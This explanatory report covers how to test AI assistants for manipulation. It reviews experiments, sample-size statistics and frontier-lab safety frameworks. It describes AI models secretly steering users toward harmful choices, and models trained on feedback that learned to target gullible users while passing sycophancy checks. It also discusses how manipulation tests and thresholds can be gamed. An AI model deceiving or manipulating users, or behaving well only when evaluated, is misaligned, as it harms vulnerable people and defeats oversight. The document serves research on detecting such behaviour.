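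Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at half strength, and the strongest version put some people off. A tester who compares only the default style with the most extreme one may therefore find a small difference and wrongly conclude that the versions in between are harmless.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is hard to interpret because the warmer versions also claimed to have experiences. Users may have revised their beliefs because of that testimony, however unreliable, rather than the warm tone. The study also measured mostly feelings and opinions. The closest it came to measuring a decision was recording whether people spent extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. Forty-four percent did, and the share did not differ reliably between the warm and cold halves of the scale.

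### Hidden aims, with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, let their models choose what to say, so their experiment controls content least, but it usefully compares two manipulative models. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated the options again. One AI tried to help the user. Another secretly aimed to steer the user towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, including guilt, charm and urgency.

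| AI | Switched to a harmful option: money | Switched to a harmful option: emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives somewhat different figures for money, 35.8% for the helpful AI and 62.3% for the hidden aim.)

The gap between the helpful AI and the other two is large, about 0.7 standard deviations, but the helpful AI recommended different things, so this is a comparison of good advice with bad advice. Comparing the last two rows is more informative about technique, and there the tactics added nothing. Google DeepMind's policy studies had a similar result.

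As in those studies, the model with only a hidden aim was free to flatter or frighten people on its own initiative, so tactics may still work. The sample is also small, with about 39 people facing each of the six combinations of AI and subject and making three decisions apiece. Even if those decisions were independent, a true difference of 10 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with the data. Tactics seemed to push people's ratings further in the financial problems and less far in the emotional ones, but this could easily be noise.

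The model with tactics used pleasantness much more than urgency, which appeared in only 3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of those about emotions. In the financial problems, 28.9% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the model with only the hidden aim. Large majorities still called both manipulative models helpful.

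### When the facts change

Studies of political persuasion and conspiracy beliefs mostly let style vary and measure the effect of information instead.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%, both in relative terms rather than percentage points. Personalization and larger models seemed to offer smaller gains. The researchers attribute the gains to the models' ability to find information quickly and use it strategically.

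The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. So the finding that information persuades is not reassuring, because some of the information is wrong, and a matched-content test alone would not detect that.

The gains from training a model to persuade are more certain than the explanation for them. This training can change the confidence, length and manner of the model's responses as well as the facts they present, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

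Conspiracy beliefs are a stricter test of whether facts matter, because many psychologists thought these beliefs met psychological needs and that people who wanted to believe would ignore counterevidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) challenges that view. In the study, 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

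A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out which part of it produced the effect. The effect persisted through most of the changes but faded when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence. That condition is nearly the reverse of a matched test, since it removes content to test whether conversation alone is enough. The reversal is inexact because a model that can't cite evidence has to fill its replies with something else, and its tone probably changes too.

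Whether people think a reply comes from an AI or a human seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, with 955 people, in which the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Cheng and colleagues told half of 801 participants that a sycophantic or critical reply came from a person, and they also found no difference. As Pennycook told MIT Sloan, "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided it bears on what people actually believe.

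Evidence has an advantage when the belief is about whether a plot happened, though, because facts bear directly on the question and people have no reason to answer before they have thought about it. No fact about the world settles whether to stay in a chat another minute, and a line that provokes curiosity or politeness can keep users there before they have weighed anything. Buying a fund lies somewhere between the two, which is one reason to test it separately instead of using a figure from politics or companion apps.

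### Style and content side by side

Experiments from 2026 that vary only the tone of AI advice on shopping or health are hard to find. The closest experiment on financial advice is the stock-ranking study by Rahman and colleagues, in which personal framing changed the rankings but matching the user's manner had no reliable effect.

Only two of the AI experiments, the stock study and the sycophancy study with fixed replies, changed something like style and something like content separately. In both, the change closer to content had the larger effect. The pattern is less consistent across the other studies. Wording had its largest effects where the options were evenly balanced or giving in had almost no downside, and its smallest where people already had views or the reply directly answered their question. These experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is better treated as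 a guess about where to look than as a rule. For the bank, it suggests testing urgency on customers who are nearly undecided, because a modest push could change their choice.

The table gives effects in standard deviations. For percentages it mostly uses *Cohen's h*, a measure roughly comparable to the *d* used for averages, and the disease-problem figures come from Klein and colleagues. The conversions differ slightly, so small gaps between rows mean little. A minus sign means the added tactics were associated with fewer harmful choices. The table omits the political and conspiracy studies because their relative changes cannot be converted to standard deviations.

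| Study | What differed | Outcome | Effect as measured | Standard deviations | Did content match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | gain or loss frame | chose the sure programme | 72% and 22% | 1.13 | nearly |
| Klein and colleagues | gain or loss frame | chose the sure programme | about 64% and 36% | 0.60 | nearly |
| O'Keefe and Jensen (2007) | gain or loss frame | persuasion to prevent disease | correlation of 0.03 | 0.06 | partly |
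| Luguri and Strahilevitz | mild pressure on screen | accepted the plan | 11% to 26% | 0.38 | same offer, more effort to refuse |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | aggressive pressure on screen | accepted the plan | 11% to 42% | 0.72 | same offer, much more effort to refuse |
| Cheng and colleagues | warm or neutral style | felt in the right | +0.12 on a 1–7 scale | 0.07 | mostly |
| Cheng and colleagues | favourable or critical verdict | felt in the right | +2.04 on a 1–7 scale | 1.3 | no, by design |
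| De Freitas and colleagues | plea to stay | time after goodbye | +26 seconds | 0.38 | partly |
| De Freitas and colleagues | "one more thing" | time after goodbye | +82 seconds | 1.02 | no, promised new content |
| Rahman and colleagues | manner matched to user | changed stock ranking | 41% to 53%, not significant | 0.25 | mostly |
| Rahman and colleagues | facts tied to user's life | changed stock ranking | 35% to 59% | 0.49 | depends on the definition |
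| Kirk and colleagues | warm or cold model for a month | emotional health | no detectable change | 0.00 | no |
| Sabour and colleagues | tactics added to a hidden aim | harmful choice about money | 61% to 60% | −0.04 | no |
| Sabour and colleagues | hidden aim or helpful AI | harmful choice about money | 61% and 28% | 0.68 | no |

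## Sample size, uncertainty and differences between people

In the two AI experiments that came closest to varying style alone, the effects of style were 0.07 and 0.25 standard deviations. On a purchase rate of 30%, these effects would be roughly 3 and 12 percentage points. The bank needs thousands of people per group to detect the smaller effect but only a few hundred to detect the larger, so it should calculate its sample size before recruiting.

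### How many people the savings trial needs

If the bank repeated its trial with different people, it would get a slightly different result. The *standard error* measures how much the result typically varies. For a difference between two purchase rates it is

standard error = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

where p₀ is the rate after the plain message, p₁ the rate after the urgent one, and n the number of people in each group.

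A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If urgency did nothing, that would still happen in 5% of trials. *Power* is the probability of declaring a difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of estimates land no lower than 0.84 standard errors below the truth. Solving for n gives a formula that Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, include in their software for planning clinical trials:

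n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a rise from 30% to 36%:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85
- 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.4404
- 0.06² = 0.0036
- n ≈ 7.85 × 0.4404 / 0.0036 ≈ 960 people per group

For a rise from 30% to 32%, the middle line becomes 0.4276 and the divisor 0.0004, so n is about 8,400. An effect a third as large needs almost nine times as many people because the formula squares the difference. Trials also need more people when the rates are close to 50%, as *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* notes. Detecting a difference of 6 points takes about 320 people per group from a baseline of 5%, and about 1,080 from a baseline of 50%. If the bank expects a fifth of participants to drop out, it should divide n by 0.8, which raises 960 to 1,200.

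A study can be large enough to detect an effect but too small to measure it precisely. Suppose the bank recruits 1,000 people per group and finds the 6-point rise. The standard error is √(0.4404/1000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or roughly 2 to 10 points. In the earlier example, the assistant used urgency in 50,000 conversations, so the 6-point estimate implied 3,000 additional purchases. Across the interval, that figure ranges from about 1,000 to 5,000.

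Significant results from small trials also exaggerate the true effect. If the true rise is 2 points and each group has 1,000 people, an estimate has to exceed about 4 points to be significant. About one trial in six will produce such an estimate, which is at least double the true effect. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes the same problem in research on how people combine information from different senses. A bank that relies only on significant results from other people's small trials will expect too large an effect and recruit too few people.

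### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the bank recruits only 100 people per group, and 30 buy after the plain message and 33 after the urgent one. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 16 percentage points. If urgency really raised purchases by 6 points, a trial this small would miss it about 85% of the time. So if "no significant difference" counts as a pass, recruiting fewer people makes it easier to pass.

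Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. But an equivalence test, like the one Rahman and colleagues used to compare their transcripts, can show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin.

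The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound, say −5 and +5 points, and runs two one-sided tests, one against each bound. If the tests reject both "−5 or lower" and "+5 or higher", the effect is close enough to zero for practical purposes. Lakens illustrates this with a study in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 people found no significant effect, which alone would have been weak evidence that there was none. But the two tests also ruled out any difference larger than 0.384 on a seven-point scale.

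The bank mainly needs the upper bound because it worries much more about urgency selling the expensive fund than about urgency putting people off. Medical researchers use a similar one-sided test, the *non-inferiority test*, to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount. Marley-Zagar and colleagues describe a trial of a shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Because the treatment was shorter, the trial's designers accepted a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower. The estimated loss was about 1%, and the trial showed significant evidence of non-inferiority.

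In the savings test, the starting assumption becomes that urgency raises purchases by at least the margin, and the bank has to collect enough data to reject it. The formula needs two changes. A one-sided 5% test uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, and the relevant distance is now from the true effect to the margin:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (margin − true effect)²

If the true rise is 2 points and the margin 5:

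- (1.645 + 0.84)² ≈ 6.18
- 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.4276
- (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009
- n ≈ 6.18 × 0.4276 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900 people per group

If there were no true effect, a sample of about 1,040 per group would be enough to show that any rise is below the margin. If the true rise were 4 points, the bank would need about 27,000 per group, because a rise just under the margin is hard to distinguish from one at the margin.

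The ordinary test and the margin test evaluate different hypotheses, so a trial has four possible outcomes. In the table, the 95% interval is for the ordinary test and the 90% interval is for the margin test. The 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, which matches a one-sided 5% test.

| People per group | Purchases, plain and urgent | 95% interval | 90% interval | Above zero? | Below 5 points? |
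|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30% and 30.5% | −1.3 to 2.3 | −1.0 to 2.0 | not shown | yes |
| 10,000 | 30% and 32% | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.9 to 3.1 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 30% and 36% | 1.9 to 10.1 | 2.5 to 9.5 | yes | not shown |
| 200 | 30% and 33% | −6.1 to 12.1 | −4.6 to 10.6 | not shown | not shown |

The trial with 10,000 people per group shows a real 2-point effect and still passes. Whether that effect is tolerable depends on how the bank or its regulator chose the margin, which is not a statistical question. The trial with 200 per group provides almost no information about the effect. If the margin is 5 points, Google DeepMind's comparison of explicit and non-explicit steering on flipped policy beliefs is also inconclusive, because its interval of −2.7 to 9.5 points includes both zero and effects above the margin.

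The tester also has to say whether the margin is in percentage points or an odds ratio, because the same odds ratio means a smaller percentage-point rise from a 5% baseline than from a 30% one. Marley-Zagar and colleagues warn that the choice of scale makes little difference to ordinary trials but can change non-inferiority trials a great deal.

### More people cannot replace more messages

All of these figures assume that every urgent message has the same effect. If the effects vary across the m matched pairs with standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimate also includes σ²/m. If σ is 4 points, as before, the true average effect is 2 and the margin is 5, then 80% power requires a total variance of at most (3 / 2.49)² ≈ 1.46 squared points. With 10 pairs, differences between messages alone contribute 16/10 = 1.6, so the trial cannot reach 80% power even with unlimited participants.

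| Matched pairs | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | no number is enough |
| 12 | 35,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 |
| 25 | 5,200 |
| 50 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 3,300 |

With 25 pairs instead of 12, the bank needs about 60,000 fewer participants across the two groups, and writing and checking the 13 extra pairs costs far less than recruiting that many people. The table is a little optimistic for the smallest sets because it treats σ as known, although a dozen pairs give only a rough estimate of it.

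The best evidence on whether 4 points is a realistic figure for σ is indirect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The average effects were small, with a median correlation of 0.10. The paper also gives *prediction intervals*, which show the plausible range for the next single study, whereas a confidence interval shows the plausible range only for the average. For gain against loss framing, the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.003 to 0.035, but the prediction interval ran from −0.149 to 0.180. A very rough conversion to purchases at a 30% baseline suggests that individual studies typically differ from the average by 7 or 8 points. Those studies also differed in audience and topic, so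 the variation between one assistant's messages is probably smaller. If it were as high as 8 points, the bank would need at least 44 pairs.

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects. The exceptions were giving more evidence, which is a choice of content rather than style, and "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales trick in which the seller says something slightly confusing and then offers a simple reason to agree. Disrupt-then-reframe also had the largest average effect of the 30, a correlation of 0.29, though from only 14 studies. Most choices of style have unreliable effects, but a tester shouldn't assume that every trick does.

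Variation between messages still matters after the assistant passes. If the average effect is 2 points and the standard deviation between messages is 4 points, nearly a quarter of urgent messages raise purchases by more than 5 points. A business that finds those messages and uses them everywhere would get an effect that the trial had seemed to rule out.

If each participant makes several choices, a study can cover more messages with fewer people, but one person's choices resemble each other. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the required number of choices by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five choices each and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3. The bank would then need 2,880 choices per group instead of 960, but they would come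 from 576 people instead of 960. If the choices were independent, 192 people would be enough. People who see five urgent messages in a row may also work out what the study is about. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for instance 40 people each responding to 40 words. Their rule is for reaction times and doesn't transfer to purchases, which people make once and with more thought.

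Simulated customers have the same problem. A tester can have a language model play thousands of savers for very little money, but *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that these personas give systematically different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. Ten thousand simulated answers to one prompt still sample only one wording. The paper proposes a test designed to hold up across many wordings.

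### When the average hides a vulnerable minority

Suppose 5% of customers are susceptible to an urgent tone, which raises their purchase rate from 30% to 70%, and everyone else ignores it. The average effect is 0.05 × 40 = 2 percentage points. In a trial with 2,900 people per group and a 5-point margin, the assistant would pass four times out of five. Each group would contain about 145 susceptible people, and in the urgent group about 58 of them would buy the more expensive fund because of the tone.

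A randomized trial cannot reveal this pattern by itself, however large it is. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out exactly how much it can reveal. Count a customer as harmed if she buys the expensive fund after the urgent message but would not have bought it after the plain one. The share of such customers lies between

max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(1 − p₀, p₁)

If 30% of customers buy without urgency and 36% buy with it, urgency could be winning over anywhere from 6% to 36% of customers. At the top of that range, it also puts off a different 30% who would otherwise have bought. If both purchase rates are 30%, the average effect is zero, but the share harmed could be as high as 30%. Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'".

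Knowing something about the customers can narrow the range. Say half of them are new to investing, and urgency raises purchases from 20% to 40% among these newcomers but lowers them from 40% to 20% among experienced investors. The overall rate is 30% with or without the urgency. But at least a fifth of the newcomers, or 10% of all customers, must have bought because of the urgency, so the lower limit rises from 0 to 10%.

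The model may also treat people differently. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval from simulated users. Some users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

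The experiment used artificial users and fairly plain hints about their character, so it shows that targeting can emerge in training, not that released models do it. Still, if a model uses false urgency with only a few customers, a tester who samples conversations with typical customers could find almost none. One precaution is to include source conversations in which the customer sounds lonely, confused or short of money, and to report propensity for those separately.

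### Testing subgroups

If the tester can identify the susceptible customers in advance, detecting the effect on them takes far fewer participants. A rise from 30% to 70% can be detected with roughly 21 susceptible people per group. If 5% of the population is susceptible, the tester would need to recruit about 420 people per group to find them, compared with the 8,400 needed to detect the 2-point average effect. A less precise marker requires more recruits. If a questionnaire flags a fifth of participants, including all the susceptible ones, the average effect among those flagged is 10 points, and the tester would need to recruit about 1,770 people per group.

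Most subgroup questions are harder to answer because the differences are smaller. To claim that urgency affects newcomers more than experienced investors, the tester has to test the difference between the two effects, because one can easily be significant and the other not even when the effects are identical. If the subgroups are equal in size, detecting a 6-point difference between their effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a 6-point average effect, or roughly 3,800 per group. That rises to about 20,000 if one subgroup is only 5% of the sample.

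Showing that an effect is below the margin is even harder for a small subgroup. If urgency's true effect on susceptible people is 2 points, the bank needs 2,900 susceptible people per group to show that the effect is below the 5-point margin. Ordinary recruitment would have to bring in about 59,000 people per group to find that many, so the bank would have to recruit susceptible people specifically.

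Sorting people into broad categories may not help much. O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at 93 average effects, each under one condition, such as a certain kind of message or audience. These were no larger than the overall averages, and 97% of the prediction intervals still included effects in both directions. Traits closer to the suspected weakness, such as money worries or difficulty with percentages, seem more useful than age or sex, but the tester has to measure them before the conversation.

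Recruiting vulnerable people is ethically difficult because those whom urgency might hurt most, such as people who are in debt, recently bereaved or living with early dementia, may be less able to give informed consent and more likely to suffer from the test. Excluding them avoids that harm, but they can still be exposed to the product after release. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowdworking platforms. They argue that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and they leave research on the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work.

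A cautious tester could work in stages, first using simulated vulnerable users to check, without putting anyone at risk, whether the model changes its tone. Volunteers who vary in financial stress or impulsiveness can then show whether the effect grows with the trait. If it does, the tester has grounds for concern about people at the far end of the scale without having recruited them. Extending the trend that far is a guess, though, and a flat trend among healthy volunteers is weak evidence about how someone in a crisis would respond. Any later trial with vulnerable people would need invented products, an explanation immediately afterwards and a rule for stopping early.

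### Many outcomes and many versions

Every additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent outcomes and no real effects, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 12 outcomes, each result must then be significant at the 0.42% level, and detecting the rise from 30% to 36% takes about 1,680 people per group instead of 960. Akbulut and colleagues corrected their 24 main tests for multiple testing but not the correlations between individual manipulative cues and outcomes, so some of those correlations are probably false alarms.

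Such corrections make harm harder to detect, which benefits a developer. Margin tests don't need them if the assistant has to stay below the margin on all 12 outcomes, because testing more outcomes doesn't increase the risk of clearing a bad model. But a good model may fail by chance. With 80% power on each of 12 independent outcomes, it would pass all of them only 7% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 6,600 people per group instead of 2,900. Outcomes in a real trial are correlated, which reduces both problems, and choosing one main outcome in advance mostly avoids them.

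The tester should publish that choice before collecting data, along with the margin, the sample size, the subgroups and the planned analysis. This is called *pre-registration*. The tester can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can distinguish planned tests from patterns found later.

Checking results as they arrive also raises the risk of false alarms. A tester who looks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has a false alarm rate of about 14%, not 5%. *Sequential designs* correct for this by setting a stricter standard at each look. One common scheme requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five looks and raises the maximum sample by roughly a quarter, from 960 to about 1,180 per group. But the trial can stop early if urgency has a large effect, so fewer people are exposed to it.

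Developers also test successive versions of a model. Suppose a developer adjusts the assistant ten times and runs a new margin test each time, but every version actually raises purchases by the full 5 points. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the developer releases that version and publishes only its result, the test looks sound. Reporting every version tested would expose the problem, and a final trial with new participants might too.

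The final trial needs new messages too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use a new and often larger set of stimuli, in case the original result depended on quirks of the first set. A developer also needs new messages because, after ten rounds of adjustment against the same hundred source answers, the assistant may have learned to be calm only in those situations.

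## Manipulation thresholds in company frameworks and in law

A margin test doesn't determine what margin the bank should use. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, OpenAI had one for persuasion until 2025, and the European Union bans some manipulative AI. But all three describe the limit in words and give no percentage-point effect or odds ratio at which a developer must act.

### Google's manipulation level

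Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It centers on "Critical Capability Levels", which describe abilities that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if a model had no safeguards. The company added the level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and still labels it "exploratory" in version 3.1, published in April 2026.

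A model reaches the level if conversations with it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

| Condition | Plain meaning | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| systematically | the effect recurs across people and conversations | how consistently |
| substantially | the effect is large | how large |
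| beliefs and behavior | people change what they think and what they do | which actions count |
| identified high-stakes contexts | the decisions matter a great deal | which contexts |
| additional harm at severe scale | severe harm follows that would not otherwise have happened | how much harm, and how to predict it from a trial |

The condition about harm is the hardest to test. Google's finance studies found changes in both beliefs and behaviour, but participants staked only a dollar on an invented fund, too little to cause severe harm. The results can inform a prediction of severe harm, but someone must still judge how many people a hostile user could reach, whether the effect would persist with real savings, and how much those people would lose. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it concentrated on the high-risk subjects where its own experts thought severe harm was most likely.

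The framework classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning harm by people who deliberately exploit the model. A savings assistant that rushed customers without being instructed to, and cost each of them a little money, would fall well short of the level, no matter how precisely the bank measured the effect. Google leaves such everyday harms to its other safety policies. It also judges whether a model is near the level mainly by efficacy, so a model that often used guilt or false urgency with no measurable effect would probably pass.

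The baseline is a world without generative AI. A new model that is no more persuasive than its predecessor could therefore still reach the level, if both were dangerous compared with leaflets and search results.

In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. The framework therefore has no tier for a model that could cost many people a moderate amount of money by manipulating them.

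### What an alert threshold triggers

Google places an *alert threshold* slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Google can base the threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information, so it may not be a single number even inside the company. The framework contains no numerical value for either the manipulation level or its alert threshold.

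When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google commits itself to the following:

1. It assesses how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, with internal and outside experts "as needed".
2. It draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, restrictions on accounts and checks on users' identity.
3. If it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

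None of this obliges Google to delay a release. Under the framework, a model that has reached neither a critical nor a tracked level poses an acceptable risk, even if it has set off an alert.

Changing the threshold can be sensible, because research on severe manipulation is new and a company that starts with a cautious guess will sometimes set it too low. But a company that changes the threshold after seeing the results has the same freedom as a tester who picks the main outcome after seeing the data. Outsiders could judge whether the change was reasonable if they knew the old and new values.

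If a model reaches the critical level, Google may release it to the public only after an internal governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. That body must consider a *safety case*, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risk enough. It can also consider what other companies' public models can do. If a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google can reason that its own release adds little harm. This may well be true for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

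Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without meeting the conditions for public release. It still has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that define it, from theft. For manipulation, it recommends measures that would stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It argues against more expensive security, saying that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

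Google's framework doesn't clearly require retesting when an update changes only a model's style. Google runs a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, in ways that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. To decide this, it considers factors such as the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores. An update that made a model warmer or more insistent could change its influence on people without changing any of these, though Google could still choose to test it again.

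### The verdicts on Gemini models

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level and that its results "did not near alert thresholds". In its summary, the company cited the model's advantage over the flashcards and the lack of a significant improvement on earlier models. The lack of improvement is reassuring only if the earlier models were well below the level.

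Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Few of the responses were overtly harmful. The prompts tested what the model would write for a malicious user, but the testers did not measure whether the text would convince anyone.

The same assessment's conclusion about cyberattacks is easier to check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then tried it on 13 more realistic challenges. The model completed none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. Readers can dispute that conclusion, but they know which result triggered the alert and what further evidence Google used. The results described here do not yet include a comparable case for manipulation.

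Google's weapons assessments show how much a model's result depends on where the company sets its thresholds. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the new version. Google attributes this to better calibration to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

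Google DeepMind also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, below the alert threshold. The model's card reports an odds ratio of 3.6, so if the threshold uses the same measure, it must be higher than 3.6. Without knowing the threshold, nobody outside Google can tell whether a result like the 4.76 from the finance studies would cross it.

The newest assessment is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It devotes about eleven pages to assessing Argon against the manipulation level, more than it gives to the corresponding assessments for cyberattacks or weapons. In the report's summary, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google lists the levels it "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching without safeguards. The list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight, but not manipulation.

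Its absence suggests that Google was less worried about manipulation than about those risks. Argon may still have reached the manipulation alert threshold, since a model can do that while remaining clearly below the critical level, as Gemini 3 Pro did in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's withdrawn category

OpenAI had a persuasion threshold nearly two years before Google introduced its manipulation level. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, set four levels for each of four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, models acting autonomously, and persuasion.

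| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | no better than traditional static content, such as search results |
| Medium | about as effective as typical human-written content |
| High | close to the strongest human persuaders, "country-wide change agents" |
| Critical | able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing any model that remained critical. This commitment was simpler than Google's, but someone still had to decide what "close to the strongest" meant.

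OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, just inside its medium-risk category for persuasion. In OpenAI's tests on political opinions, the model's articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's voice as low risk.

For later models, OpenAI relied more on tests that were cheaper to repeat. One used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters compared the models' arguments with replies from the forum, and o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, scored around the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI described anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman, which was probably the closest it came to a numerical threshold. But the raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, and people are poor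 at judging what influences them.

Other tests set one model against another. In "MakeMePay", a model posing as a con artist tried to get a second model to hand over money. In "Make Me Say", a model tried to get another to say a codeword. OpenAI rated both o1 and GPT-4.5 as medium risk for persuasion, so this category did not block the release of either model.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the revised criteria. The new version covered only risks of harm that was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations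 of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

OpenAI's decision is defensible because persuasion usually does its damage gradually and through many people's decisions, which makes it hard to say which release caused which harm. Google also believes that harm from manipulation would come slowly, but it kept the category and recommended less demanding security. The main loss from OpenAI's decision is a commitment to check before release. A ban on political campaigning can stop some users from exploiting a persuasive model after it is public, but it doesn't stop a savings assistant from pressuring customers or require anyone to find out how persuasive the model is.

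The old levels would have been awkward to keep. In the 2026 experiments, AI out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. That could arguably put some current models at "high", which OpenAI had defined by comparison with the strongest humans. OpenAI could have disputed this, since a skilled debater is not quite a "country-wide change agent", but the 2023 rules would have required it to settle the point before releasing such a model.

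### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no persuasion threshold. In it, the company acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to support a commitment. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for persuasion or manipulation.

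xAI does test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes "harmful manipulation" among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, and describes the threat as large-scale disinformation and damage to society's ability to know what is true. The test is Make Me Say. Grok 4.20 had 15 turns to get a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model, to say a codeword without guessing it. It won 8% of games, compared with 13% for Grok 4.

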